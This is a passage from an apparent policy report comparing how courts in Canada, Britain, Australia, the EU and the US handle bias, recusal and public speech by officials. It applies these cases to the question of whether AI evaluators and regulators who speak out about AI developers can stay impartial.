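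In *Save St. Ann's Academy Coalition et al. v. Victoria (City) et al* (1991), the British Columbia Court of Appeal found that a second public office was not such an interest. Two councillors had voted on a rezoning while also sitting on a provincial commission. The court let the vote stand because the law required two councillors to serve on the commission, and these two had kept an open mind and were free to vote either way.

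Courts are less tolerant of councillors who rule on an individual application. Daly describes a 2013 Alberta case in which a councillor had recently proposed a complete ban on quarrying, one that a later council could lift only with a super-majority. The court held that the councillor could not then decide whether to grant a quarrying permit.

Administrative Law Matters explains such rulings by how close an official's remarks are to the decision, in time and in subject. Daly contrasts Wells with a transport commissioner who gave a speech on railway policy about six weeks before a hearing on whether Canadian Pacific could stop running a passenger train. A court let the commissioner sit. Subject seems to explain most of the difference, since the timing was similar: Wells spoke on 13 November, about five weeks before his own hearing opened. But he attacked the expenses the board was about to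 examine, whereas the commissioner had mentioned neither the train nor the company.

Judge David Stratas (2024), in *Teksavvy Solutions Inc. v. Bell Canada*, also saw little problem with general speeches. TekSavvy, a small internet provider, had lost a case in which Canada's telecommunications regulator raised the rates TekSavvy paid to use larger companies' networks. TekSavvy complained that the regulator's chair had promoted a particular model of competition in speeches. Stratas replied that the chair had only described the regulator's longstanding policy, which was appropriate for the head of a prominent agency. The chair had not backed any party's position in a pending case or suggested that the policy could never change. TekSavvy had also known about the speeches throughout the case but didn't object until it lost. Stratas did not want parties to "hide in the weeds", saving a complaint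 in case they lost.

The chair's private contacts worried Stratas more. The chair had met a senior officer of Bell Canada, one of the larger companies, while the regulator was still considering the rates. This complaint failed too, because the only record from around that time listed the meeting's subject as broadcasting, but Stratas warned that meetings without independent witnesses could be "a recipe for trouble". The Supreme Court of Canada (2025) declined to hear a further appeal. Stratas's warning probably also applies to AI evaluators, who constantly talk to developers without rivals being able to hear and answer, as they could with a speech.

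### An auditor at a press conference

The leading British case, *Porter v Magill* (2001), is about John Magill, an auditor of Westminster City Council in London who announced his findings too early. According to the House of Lords, the council's Conservative leaders had sold off council homes in marginal wards because they expected the new owners to vote Conservative. In January 1994, during his inquiry, Magill presented his provisional findings on television in what a court later called "florid language". A security guard appeared to be protecting a stack of ring binders labelled with the name of Magill's firm. Magill eventually found that three councillors and three officers had cost the council about £31 million through wilful misconduct and were liable to repay it. The council's leader, Dame Shirley Porter, and her deputy argued that the press conference made him look biased.

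The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, used the case to settle the test for apparent bias. Lord Hope wrote that the test is whether a fair-minded and informed observer who had considered the facts would conclude that there was "a real possibility" of bias (opinion republished by the barristers' chambers Drystone, 2023). Until then, English judges had asked whether they themselves saw a real danger of bias, a test that Australia's highest court had criticised for giving too little weight to public perception. Lord Hope's test brought England into line with Scotland, most of the Commonwealth and the European Court of Human Rights.

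The Lords ruled for Magill in what *Wilful Misconduct* (2002), a note on the judgment, calls the "homes for votes" saga. Lord Hope called the press conference an exercise in self-promotion and an error of judgment, but Magill had stressed that his findings were provisional, and he later dropped the accusations against three people. Lord Hope gave no weight to Magill's own assurances that he was unbiased, and said that Porter's fears mattered only if they were objectively justified. It also helped that, although Magill had acted as investigator, prosecutor and judge, a court had then reheard the whole case with the power to replace his decision.

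The observer in this test knows much more than the public. An appeal judge had accepted that a casual viewer might have thought Magill biased, and Lord Hope did not disagree, but the test does not depend on what a casual viewer would think. The observer even seems to know how the inquiry ended, since Lord Hope relied on what Magill did after the press conference. Groves (2009), in *The Rule Against Bias*, calls this observer a "fiction". An AI auditor could therefore satisfy a British court and still lose the trust of people who saw only the auditor's press conference.

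### A judge who wrote about insurers

English judges had been less forgiving about published opinions two years earlier. Bill Braithwaite, a barrister and part-time judge, edited a standard guide to personal injury awards. According to Insurance Age's *Legal warfare over damages*, he awarded Margaret Timmins £227,000 in her case against Timothy Gormley. Gormley's insurers, who would have to pay, appealed because Braithwaite had written articles hostile to insurers.

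Maitland Chambers' *Locabail (UK) Ltd v (1) Bayfield Properties Ltd (1999)* summarises the results of this appeal and several others about bias that the Court of Appeal heard together. In this one, the court ordered a retrial because it thought someone with such pronounced views might unconsciously have favoured the injured person, even though the complaint was about Braithwaite's opinion of insurers in general, not any comment on the claim. The same reasoning could disqualify a regulator known for hostility to AI developers in general.

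The court accepted that judges may write articles, which it said could help the administration of justice, but it objected to intemperate language about subjects they would have to rule on. *Courting Controversy*, Moran's study of judges' speeches and writing in New Zealand and elsewhere, also concludes that judges should be free to speak if they are careful about tone, and that silence would be worse. A rule about tone has the weakness that Rabkin saw in the American ruling against Pertschuk, because an equally prejudiced but more polite judge would have kept the case. Still, angry language may be some evidence of how firmly a person holds a view.

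A judge's ties to a group matter much more if the group is a party to the case. In *Regina v. Bow Street Metropolitan Stipendiary Magistrate and Others, Ex parte Pinochet* (1999), the House of Lords had to set aside its own earlier ruling on whether Britain could extradite Chile's former dictator. The human rights group Amnesty International had joined the case, and one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, was the unpaid chairman of a charity closely linked to it. Nobody had told Pinochet's side. The link disqualified Lord Hoffmann automatically, whatever an observer would have thought.

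In *Helow v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2008), by contrast, the judge's group was not involved in the case. A Palestinian asylum seeker complained that the judge who rejected her case belonged to an association of Jewish lawyers whose magazine had published strongly pro-Israel articles. The Lords held that membership alone did not show that the judge shared the views in the magazine. The result might have been different if the judge had endorsed the articles. On this reasoning, ties to effective altruism would not be enough to disqualify an AI evaluator, but signing a statement that condemned a company could be.

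British courts have also distinguished past jobs from future ones. In one of the appeals decided with Timmins's, a woman was suing the tax authority over events between 1985 and 1994, and the chairman of the tribunal had worked there from 1958 to 1961. The court dismissed the suggestion of bias as fanciful. But in a dispute over fixed prices for over-the-counter medicines, two trade associations asked Penelope Rowlatt, an economist sitting on the court, to step aside because she had applied during the case for a job at a consultancy whose director was an expert witness against them. The Court of Appeal agreed that she had to step aside, in a judgment available on BAILII, a free legal database.

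### Councillors who campaign before they vote

English lawyers distinguish predetermination, which is making a decision with a closed mind, from predisposition, which is only leaning towards one side. Elected councillors are allowed to be predisposed, since people vote for them partly because of what they promise to do. But fear of lawsuits led many councils to advise members to say nothing about planning applications they would vote on.

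Parliament tried to end this caution with section 25 of the Localism Act 2011. A court may no longer find that a councillor had a closed mind, or appeared to have one, just because they had earlier done something that revealed a view on the matter. The words "just because" leave room for other evidence, such as a councillor's refusal to look at the planning officers' report. The protection covers councillors, whom voters can remove, but not judges or the staff of national regulators.

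### A minister on the radio

Australian judges ask whether a fair-minded lay observer might reasonably fear that the decision-maker might not be impartial. The two uses of "might" make this test look easier to meet than the British one, but in *Ebner v Official Trustee in Bankruptcy* (2000) the High Court of Australia required challengers to identify what could lead the judge to decide the case on something other than its merits, and then to explain how it would have that effect. The judge in *Ebner* had an indirect interest in a bank's shares, and the Court saw no realistic way for the case to affect their value. Requiring an explanation is also a useful answer to vague complaints about an evaluator's associations, because a critic would have to show how membership of some movement could distort a particular test.

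In *Minister for Immigration v Jia Legeng* (2001), the High Court considered an elected politician's comments on an individual case. A tribunal had found that Jia, a Chinese man convicted of a serious sexual offence, was of good character and could stay in the country. The immigration minister, Philip Ruddock, criticised the tribunal on the radio and said he did not believe that people who had committed such serious crimes were of good character. He later overrode the tribunal and cancelled Jia's visa.

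The majority upheld Ruddock's decision. It reasoned that a minister answers to parliament and the voters and does not need to be as detached as a judge, and that Ruddock's remarks showed a strong view but not one he was incapable of changing. He was deciding one named person's case, and American courts are usually strictest about decisions of that kind. Even in Australia, an appointed regulator who had discussed a company's case on the radio in this way could not count on the same treatment.

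### Experts who only advise

EU law is particularly relevant to evaluators because it covers people who give scientific advice but make no decisions themselves. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles everyone to have EU institutions and agencies handle their affairs impartially. Nobody involved may actually be biased (subjective impartiality), and the institution must offer enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias (objective impartiality). In *Porter*, Lord Hope quoted nearly the same objective test from the European Court of Human Rights.

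The EU's Court of Justice enforced the objective part of impartiality in *August Wolff* (2019). The European Medicines Agency was reviewing the safety of a hormone cream, and a committee of national experts was preparing its advice. The committee's lead expert on the cream worked for the German medicines regulator. That regulator had already refused to renew the company's licence and was defending the refusal in court. The Court of Justice annulled the resulting decision as far as it affected the company, without requiring proof that the lead expert was actually biased.

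In *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), the Court annulled the European Commission's refusal to authorise a drug for alcohol dependence because an expert consulted by the European Medicines Agency was also working on a rival product. It did so even though the expert was only one member of an advisory group. The same duty of impartiality applies to the AI Office when it relies on outside experts, including the scientific panel set up under the AI Act.

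The two rulings are mainly about conflicts of interest, because the first expert had a professional connection to one side of a lawsuit and the second had ties to a competitor. Neither expert had campaigned for anything, so the rulings give only indirect guidance on an expert who has no such ties but has publicly called for a ban on a product.

### The four systems compared

| | What the court asks | When stricter limits apply | Through whose eyes |
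|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | For policymakers, whether arguing with them would be futile; for hearings, whether there is a reasonable fear of bias | Once the board sets a hearing date | An informed person who is realistic and practical |
| United Kingdom | Whether there is a real possibility of bias; for councillors, whether the mind was closed | No fixed date | A fair-minded and informed observer |
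| Australia | Whether the decision-maker might not be impartial, and how the alleged cause would have that effect; for ministers, whether the view could still change | No fixed date; the office matters more | A fair-minded lay observer |
| European Union | Whether the institution has excluded legitimate doubt about bias | From the choice of expert advisers onwards | The court's, looking for doubts that are objectively justified |

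In Canada, the official who said that no company should ever release a frontier model's weights could probably still help write a general rule, as long as they remained willing to listen. British and Australian courts would probably be lenient too, though their most generous rulings protect politicians.

The official would have more trouble with a named company's licence application. A Canadian court might follow the quarrying case and disqualify them even if the speech came before the application. A British court would look at how heated the speech was, and Braithwaite's articles suggest that it could disqualify the official even if they had not named the company. In Australia, the company could easily satisfy *Ebner*'s second step, because someone who believes that no model should qualify has an obvious reason to reject this one. In the EU, the company could object even if the official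 had only written the technical advice and somebody else had signed the refusal.

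## How does recusal work in practice?

In the United States, a company that wants an official recused from its case often has to ask that same official. The procedure depends on the official's job. Ordinary federal employees follow an ethics regulation, federal judges follow a statute, and bodies such as the FTC also have their own rules.

### Federal employees

Staff at the US testing centre work for the Commerce Department, so the general impartiality rule applies to them. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), employees must consider stepping aside when a party to a matter is, for example, a close relative, a business partner, an employer from the past year or an organisation they help run. They stay out if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality, unless a designated official authorises them to take part.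 The rule covers matters with specific parties, such as a contract or a licence, but not general rulemaking, as CDC's *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties* explains. A test of one company's AI model would probably count as a matter with specific parties, since one example in the regulation concerns a test of one manufacturer's jet engine.

The employee usually raises the problem, but a supervisor can too, and the designated official can act without a request. The regulation gives the company no formal way to object. The official weighs the doubt about impartiality against the government's need for this employee, considering how much discretion the work involves and how hard it would be to reassign. In another example, a tax auditor's child takes a job with the company under audit. The official might still let the auditor finish, because the audit is nearly complete, nobody else knows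 the case well and other officials will review the result. For the same reasons, a specialist could stay on an AI evaluation if a colleague checked the findings.

To recuse, an employee stops working on the matter. Most employees need not file anything, though the regulation calls a written notice prudent. An authorisation is put in writing if someone requests it, and the Justice Department's *502 Determinations* includes a sample memo. Recused employees can continue their other work, sometimes including work on the same company. For example, a new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission might have to stay out of an insider-trading investigation of their old firm but could get permission to review its routine filings.

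The administration reportedly removed Collin Burns from the US centre for having worked at Anthropic, but these rules offered a milder solution. Burns would ordinarily have had to stay out of matters involving Anthropic for a year after leaving the company, unless the designated official decided otherwise. A director who cannot work on tests of a leading developer is at a disadvantage, but a deputy could have handled them.

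The regulation places much less weight on opinions. A note at the end says that it does not suggest employees should stay out of a matter because of their "political, religious, or moral views". Paying dues or donating to an organisation does not count as active participation in it, so a tester can donate to an AI safety group without triggering this part of the rule. Employees can still ask for a ruling on other circumstances that worry them, which might include public statements about a company. According to a note reproduced by CustomsMobile, supervisors can also reassign work because of appearances that the rule does not cover. A manager could therefore move an outspoken tester to other work without any finding of bias, which is convenient for the manager but gives the tester little protection.

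### Judges who commit themselves

The U.S. Code's *Disqualification of justice, judge, or magistrate judge* requires federal judges to step aside whenever their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". It also lists specific grounds for recusal, such as personal bias for or against a party. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 28, §455*, the parties can waive an objection based only on appearances once the judge has disclosed the problem on the record, but they can't waive the listed grounds. A judge who discovers a financial interest after spending a lot of time on a case can sometimes sell the interest and stay on the case, according to FindLaw's *28 U.S.C. § 455*.

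The American Bar Association's model code for judges has a separate rule about speech, Rule 2.11(A)(5), which many states have adopted. In the version published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, judges must step aside if they have made a public statement that "commits or appears to commit the judge to reach a particular result" in the case. The rule covers only statements made while the person was a judge or judicial candidate, and it exempts what judges say in court or in their rulings.

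A candidate who says that rent control is unconstitutional has expressed an opinion about the law, but one who promises to strike down a particular city's rent control has made a commitment and should not hear the landlords' lawsuit. The words "appears to commit" leave plenty of room to argue about statements that fall between these two. But the rule has an advantage over Minnesota's announce clause, which the Supreme Court struck down in *White*, because candidates can say what they like and are kept only from cases they have promised to decide in a certain way. An equivalent rule for AI would let a regulator give a speech about dangerous models in general but take the regulator off any licence application they had promised to refuse.

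### Rehnquist's defence of judges with opinions

William Rehnquist's remark that a judge with a blank mind would be unqualified, which the Supreme Court later quoted in *White*, comes from a memorandum explaining why he would not recuse himself from *Laird v. Tatum*, a challenge to the Army's surveillance of civilians. Before joining the Court, he had been a senior Justice Department lawyer and had publicly defended the legality of government surveillance. He voted with the five-to-four majority against the challengers, who then asked him to disqualify himself. He noted in the memorandum (Rehnquist, 1972) that no Justice seemed ever to have given reasons for such a decision before.

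Rehnquist's argument, in the memorandum published by the U.S. Supreme Court, rests mostly on what earlier Justices had done. Hugo Black had helped write a labour law as a senator and later voted to uphold it. Felix Frankfurter had written a well-known attack on court orders against strikes and helped draft the law restricting them, and he later wrote the Court's opinion in a leading case about that law. Robert Jackson sat in a case on a question he had already answered as Attorney General, and changed his mind. Rehnquist thought that chance largely determined whether a new Justice's opinions were already public, so being on the public record should not by itself disqualify anyone.

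He also argued that a judge's duty to sit when nothing disqualifies them is as strong as the duty to withdraw when something does. Nobody can replace an absent Supreme Court Justice, and a tied vote leaves the lower court's ruling in place and the legal question unsettled. Without Rehnquist, the surveillance case would have ended in a tie and the challengers would have kept their appeals court victory.

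The historical examples show that Justices rarely withdrew, but they do not by themselves show that the Justices were right to stay. Rehnquist admitted that fair-minded judges might disagree with him. The law at the time also left it to the judge's own "opinion" whether sitting would be improper. In 1974 Congress replaced that wording with the present test, which is whether others might reasonably question the judge's impartiality. But Rehnquist's argument about chance is still a good one, because a rule that disqualifies people only for published opinions favours those who kept the same opinions to themselves.

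Rehnquist was less tolerant of people who speak while seeking the job. He thought a nominee who made specific statements about the law would seem to be promising votes in return for confirmation. The commitment rule reflects a similar worry.

### Lina Khan and Facebook

Lina Khan became chair of the FTC in June 2021. She was known for a 2017 article criticising Amazon, and had worked on a congressional investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Within weeks, Amazon petitioned for her recusal from the FTC's investigations of the company, and Facebook filed a petition on 14 July. The FTC had sued Facebook in federal court the previous December for monopolising social networking. According to the FTC's *Order Denying Petition for Recusal*, the agency's secretary rejected Facebook's petition because the Commission had no proceeding of its own pending at the time.

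In August 2021 Khan joined a three-to-two vote to file a new version of the lawsuit, after a judge had dismissed the first one. Facebook asked the court to dismiss the new version because she had taken part in the vote. Judge James Boasberg refused in January 2022. He reasoned that commissioners who vote to sue in federal court are acting like prosecutors, since a judge will decide the case, and prosecutors need not be as neutral as judges. He therefore found the cases in which courts had disqualified Paul Rand Dixon irrelevant. MLex's *Big Tech push to get Khan, Kanter recused takes hit* reports that Boasberg added that prosecutors must not act from improper motives, but said Khan's views did not suggest an "axe to grind" based on personal animosity or money.

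Khan's role changed in the next dispute, which was over a plan by Facebook, by then called Meta, to buy Within Unlimited, a maker of virtual-reality fitness apps. The FTC asked a federal court to block the deal, and in August 2022 it also began an in-house case that the commissioners, including Khan, might have to decide on appeal. Meta had already petitioned for Khan's recusal and reserved the right to object to her in other matters too (Meta 2022).

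The objection rested on what Khan had said before joining the FTC. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* lists examples. In 2017 Khan signed a letter urging the FTC to prohibit mergers between Facebook and companies with promising new products. In a 2018 interview she said that if Facebook announced another acquisition the next day, she hoped the FTC would "look at that very closely and block it". In 2020 she wrote on Twitter that Facebook was repeating its old strategy in virtual reality and that enforcers had to stop it.

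The FTC's top ethics official, Lorielle Pankey, advised Khan to step aside. In a memo of 31 August 2022, Pankey expressed "strong reservations" about Khan judging a merger so soon after calling on the FTC to block any future acquisition by Facebook (Brown, *FTC Chair Lina Khan Ignored Ethics Official's Advice About Meta Case*, 2023). She accepted that Boasberg's ruling allowed Khan to act as a prosecutor, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Letter To IG Katsaros on DAEO Pankey* (2023). She also left the choice to Khan and concluded that taking part would not be an ethics violation (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Rejected Ethics Advice for Khan Recusal on Meta Case*, 2023). Wilson explains that ethics staff can forbid participation because of a financial interest or a close relationship, but can only recommend recusal over other concerns, such as past statements.

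Under the FTC's rules, the challenged commissioner answers first, and the others vote if the commissioner refuses to withdraw. Khan refused in September. Her statement of reasons accidentally went to the FTC lawyers who were opposing the merger, and the other commissioners had to hold an emergency meeting before giving Meta a copy. On 1 February 2023 they voted two to one to let her stay, with Wilson, the only Republican, dissenting.

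The majority pointed out that Khan spoke before the merger existed, and that nearly all her remarks concerned social networks. They argued that the President had nominated her partly because of this experience, and that Meta had completed other acquisitions while she was chair without an FTC challenge. Their claim that Meta was "effectively, a different acquiring company" because it had changed its name and focus is hard to take seriously.

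Wilson replied that Khan's view of this merger was clear because she had called for the FTC to block all of them. Wilson saw no evidence that Khan had ever voted on any of the acquisitions that went through. Wilson also relied on a 1966 case in which a court disqualified Dixon from judging drug companies because he had investigated the same facts for a Senate committee. The majority answered that the congressional investigation of Facebook had examined eleven markets, none of them virtual reality. Wilson listed passages in the resulting report about Facebook's purchases of virtual-reality companies, and some of those passages reappeared in the FTC's complaint.

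Wilson had the better argument about the interview. Khan hoped the FTC would block whatever Facebook bought next, so her remark is still a problem even though the Within merger was proposed later. But people speak loosely in interviews, and Khan also said the FTC should look closely at the deal first. The judges' commitment rule would not have covered her remarks either, because she made them before her nomination.

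No court settled the question. Around the time of the vote, a federal judge refused to block the deal (Fortune, 2023), and the FTC dropped its in-house case later that month.

### Decisions already taken

If an official who should have withdrawn has already voted, a court can cancel the decision and send the case back. In the Cinderella case, the commissioners had to reconsider the same evidence without Dixon. Employees who break an ethics rule can also face discipline. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, and its *Recusal Rules for Administrative Adjudicators* (2018) treats such discipline as a separate matter from whether the right person decided the case.

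When an AI evaluator should have stepped aside but didn't, the natural remedy is for someone else to repeat the test, since the evaluator's report contains no order for a court to cancel. Repeating the test is easy if it is automated but could take weeks if experts have to probe the model by hand.

### When nobody else can decide

Under the rule of necessity, officials who would normally have to withdraw may stay if nobody else can decide the matter. Under the Maine Code of Judicial Conduct (*Me. Code. Jud. Cond. 2.11*), judges in this position should disclose the problem and transfer the case once they can. The concern that nobody else could decide the case also helped the commissioners in *Cement Institute*. Wilson thought it did not help Khan, because the other commissioners could have acted without her.

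A small body can lose its quorum, the minimum number of members needed to act, or end up with a tied vote well before every member has withdrawn. Wilson's resignation from the FTC soon after the Meta decision left three commissioners. If the in-house case had continued and Khan had stepped aside, the remaining two might have disagreed. ACUS accepts that agencies may need more flexible rules on apparent bias for this reason. A small AI licensing board could reduce the problem by appointing substitutes in advance.

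### Officials who judge themselves

The obvious weakness of these procedures is that people rule on objections to themselves. The Supreme Court generally leaves the decision to the Justice concerned, as Rehnquist (1980) confirmed in *Hanrahan Et Al. v. Hampton Et Al* while ruling on another request for his own recusal. The usual defence is that the challenged person knows the facts best. That may justify letting them respond to the objection first, but it is a poor reason to let them decide it.

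ACUS recommends that parties be able to petition for recusal, that the challenged adjudicator rule first, and that someone else in the agency hear any appeal. Both decision-makers should give written reasons, and the agency should publish them where it can. ACUS also recognises that a speech advocating a policy can damage an adjudicator's apparent impartiality without breaking any ethics rule. But its recommendation does not apply to agency heads, so it would not have covered Khan.

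Richard Klingler, a lawyer who voted against the recommendation, argued that agency adjudicators, unlike independent judges, are supposed to carry out the policies of an elected president. He said recusal rules that treat policy statements as bias would make adjudicators less accountable to voters. This is a reasonable defence of officials who announce how they interpret the law, but a weaker one for those who announce what they will find about a particular company.

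The FTC's system improves on pure self-judgment because the other commissioners vote, but their vote on Khan's recusal split along party lines. The commission also kept Pankey's advice secret, over Wilson's objection, arguing that staff give more candid advice when they do not expect it to be published. Bloomberg obtained the full memo only in June 2023. By then Khan had told a House hearing that there were no instances in which she had not followed the ethics official's advice. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Brown, called this "clearly false". William Kovacic, a former Republican chair of the FTC, said that ignoring such advice was "playing with fire".

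Pankey, the adviser, then faced a complaint herself. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Asks FTC IG To Investigate Ethics Officer* (2023) revealed that she owned more than $15,000 of Meta stock when she recommended Khan's recusal. The FTC defended her, according to MLex's *FTC defends ethics official who held Meta stocks*. An agency that asks for advice about apparent bias should probably get it from someone with no stake in the company, though Pankey's shares do not make her reasoning wrong.

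### Objections as a tactic

Companies have an incentive to seek the removal of their toughest critics, biased or not. The Daily Dot reported that lawmakers who supported Khan accused the technology companies of trying to "bully" their regulators. American law discourages weak objections by presuming that officials are impartial and making the challenger prove otherwise. Government lawyers also need written approval from a senior official before asking a judge to step aside, according to the Justice Department's *Judicial Disqualification*.

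A company's self-interest is a bad reason to dismiss its objection. Meta stood to gain from Khan's absence, but the FTC's ethics official shared its concern about her judging the merger. Written reasons from someone other than the challenged official would help distinguish reasonable concerns from attempts to remove a critic. They would also protect an outspoken AI regulator whom a company had accused unfairly.

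## What may government staff say in public?

Government employees face limits on what they say in public even when they have no case to recuse themselves from. Most of these limits exist so that politicians can trust their staff. A new minister has to believe that officials who served the last government will work equally well for this one. Such political neutrality is different from keeping an open mind about evidence, because a tester who has never expressed an opinion in public may still dismiss a surprising result. Neutrality rules therefore do little to prevent prejudgment, although they remove one reason for suspecting it.

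### Britain's civil service codes

The UK AI Security Institute belongs to a government department, so its civil servants must follow the Civil Service Code, which sets out four values. Integrity means putting public service before personal interests, and honesty means being truthful and open. Objectivity requires officials to base their advice on rigorous analysis of the evidence and not to ignore inconvenient facts. Impartiality requires them to act on the merits of each case and to serve governments of different parties equally well. A tester who ignored a result that contradicted their published opinions would breach objectivity, even if ministers trusted them.

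The Civil Service Management Code adds limits on political activity that depend on rank. Industrial staff are mostly free to take part in politics off duty. Senior officials, roughly from Grade 7 upwards, may not take part in national politics, and most staff in between need permission. The Code counts speaking or writing publicly on "matters of national political controversy" as national political activity, even when it isn't partisan. A senior tester's public support for a ban on superintelligence might therefore be acceptable while few politicians care about the subject, but break the rules once the parties disagree about it.

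Under a separate rule, staff of every rank need their department's approval before making any public statement that draws on official information or experience gained in the job. This matters more to AI testers than the political limits do, because almost anything useful they could say about the risks of frontier models draws on their work. Someone who signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence with their job title would clearly need approval. If they left out the title, they could argue that the signature drew on nothing official, though people would probably still notice where they worked. These codes do not cover unpaid outside advisers such as David Nutt, whom a minister dismissed from a drugs panel in 2009.

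Despite needing clearance, the institute publishes technical papers, blog posts and a report on trends in frontier AI. But the department decides whether to publish, rather than the scientist who did the work.

### The Hatch Act

American law is more lenient about policy advocacy. The Hatch Act of 1939 restricts only federal employees' partisan activity. They may not engage in it on duty or in a federal building, and they may never run for partisan office or ask for political donations. Most can campaign for candidates in their own time.

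A tester at the US centre could therefore sign the superintelligence statement without breaking the Act. Speaking at a rally for a candidate who promised the same ban would count as partisan activity, but the tester could still do it while off duty. Other laws forbid agencies to spend public money on lobbying Congress, so the tester could not run a campaign for the ban from the office. Employees still have a legal right to contact Congress themselves.

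The Act is stricter for some agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking service. Its employees may not take an active part in campaigns even off duty. This could matter for AI testing because a June 2026 executive order gave the NSA a large role in it. According to Budd, the order required the NSA, the Treasury and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Someone who moved from the Commerce Department's centre to the NSA to run much the same tests would have to stop campaigning at weekends.

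In 1973, in a case brought by the letter carriers' union, the Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of the Act that barred most federal employees from campaigning even in their own time. The Court reasoned that officials must avoid letting politics influence how they apply the law, and must also "appear to the public to be avoiding it". Congress relaxed the ban in 1993, evidently believing that employees could campaign off duty and still do their jobs fairly.

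### What the Constitution protects

Government employees can still get into trouble with their managers for speech that the Hatch Act allows. Three main Supreme Court cases determine how much the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects them.

An Illinois school board dismissed Marvin Pickering, a high school teacher, for writing a letter to a local newspaper that criticised how the board raised money and how much of it went to sport. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the US Supreme Court ruled for him. It weighed his interest, as a citizen, in commenting on matters of public concern against the government's interest, as an employer, in running its services efficiently. Some of his claims were wrong, but he had not lied or been reckless, and the letter had not disrupted the school. The Court added that teachers are the people most likely to have informed opinions on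 how schools should spend their money, so the public loses those opinions if teachers can't speak.

AI testers can say the same about AI policy. But Pickering did not work closely with the board members he criticised, whereas the US centre tests models under voluntary agreements. A developer might stop cooperating if one of the centre's testers publicly condemned it, and the government could then cite real disruption. A junior employee also has more freedom than a senior one. In 1987 the Court protected a clerk in a Texas constable's office who had said, after someone shot President Reagan, that she hoped the next attempt would succeed. The Court ruled for her partly because she had no policymaking role and little contact with the public.

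*Pickering* deals with punishment after somebody has spoken, while *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995) dealt with a ban imposed in advance. Congress had forbidden federal employees to accept payment for any speech or article, even one unrelated to their work. The plaintiffs included a postal worker who lectured on the Quaker religion and a government microbiologist who reviewed dance performances. The Court struck down the ban for them and other employees below the most senior grades. When the government restricts the speech of a large group in advance, it must show that the harm it fears is real and outweighs the interests of all those employees and their potential audiences.

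A rule against all policy advocacy by AI testers would face this heavier burden, so it would be harder to defend than disciplining one tester for one damaging statement. The government would still have a better case than it had in 1995, because a tester's speeches about AI are much more closely related to the job than dance reviews are to microbiology. But even speech about the job has some protection. Two employees of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) who often criticised its hazardous waste policy challenged its rule on travel expenses. The rule let staff accept expenses from outside groups for speeches the agency had approved as official, but not for unofficial speeches about its work. In *Sanjour v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit sided with the employees, because the rule in effect let outside groups pay for travel by staff who agreed with the agency but not by those who disagreed.

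The third case, *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), removed First Amendment protection from what government employees say as part of their jobs. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, wrote a memo recommending that his office drop a case because he thought the police had misled a judge to get a search warrant. He said his superiors punished him for it. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment did not protect the memo because he had written it as an employee and not as a citizen. In 2014 the Court clarified that this rule covers only speech that is ordinarily part of an employee's job, not all speech about the job.

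Under these cases, the Constitution may protect an AI evaluator who writes to a newspaper urging Congress to slow AI down, but it gives the same evaluator no right to publish a test report, or even to complain if a manager rewrites it. This is an odd result, because the report is probably more valuable to the public than the letter and less likely to be biased.

### Outside talks and scientific findings

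Federal ethics rules bar employees from taking outside payment for talks or articles related to their official duties, and from revealing non-public information. Employees who use their job title on an article in a scientific journal generally have to add that the views are their own. A tester can give an unpaid conference talk calling for tougher regulation, but can't support the argument with an unpublished result.

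A 2008 Commerce Department order on public communications gives the department's scientists some of the protection *Garcetti* denies them. Managers review research before staff publish or present it, but they may not refuse approval because of what the research implies for policy, budgets or management. If that rule covered a model evaluation, an official could not block its release simply because it embarrassed the administration or a developer. But the protection excludes classified and proprietary information, and testing an unreleased model tends to involve a developer's secrets.

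Protection for scientists also depends on who enforces it. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, under which research should be transparent, reproducible, open about uncertainty and free of conflicts of interest. Few scientists would object to those standards. The order also returned agencies to the scientific integrity policies they had before President Biden took office, and it put a senior political appointee in each agency in charge of alleged violations. An appointee could justify suppressing a finding by calling it too uncertain. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order, arguing that it would let appointees overrule results they disliked.

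### Weaker job protection since 2025

Many federal employees have also become easier to dismiss. In February 2026 the government's personnel office completed a rule creating a new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, for career staff who influence policy. It expected about 50,000 posts to move into the category. The president decides which posts to move. Employees in these posts lose the usual procedures before dismissal and the right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases. Under the 2025 order behind the rule, they need not support the president personally, but they can be dismissed for failing to implement the administration's policies faithfully.

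A specialist who only runs tests may not count as influencing policy, but the head of a testing team who helps decide which risks the government worries about plausibly would. For about half of 2025, the board had too few members to decide cases, so even employees who kept their right of appeal had to wait.

Signing a group statement can put a government employee's job at risk. At the end of June 2025, EPA employees published a "declaration of dissent" accusing the administration of ignoring science and undermining the agency's mission. Within days the EPA put about 140 signers on leave, and it later dismissed several. The agency said it had a "zero-tolerance policy" for staff who undermined the administration's agenda. When employees of the National Institutes of Health published a similar letter the same month, the director agreed to meet them. *Pickering* applied equally to both groups,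 so a tester considering a public letter about AI would learn more about the risk from their agency's politics than from the case law.

### Canada, Australia and the European Union

Neil Fraser, a supervisor in a Canadian tax office, campaigned in the press and on the radio against the government's plan to go metric, and later against its constitutional reforms. He was dismissed after he continued despite two suspensions. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the dismissal in *Fraser v. Public Service Staff Relations Board* (1985). Although his job had nothing to do with metric measurements, the Court found that such sustained and visible attacks made him look unfit to serve the government impartially. But it accepted that public servants may speak out if the government breaks the law, or if its policies endanger people's life, health or safety. This exception could be very useful to AI testers.

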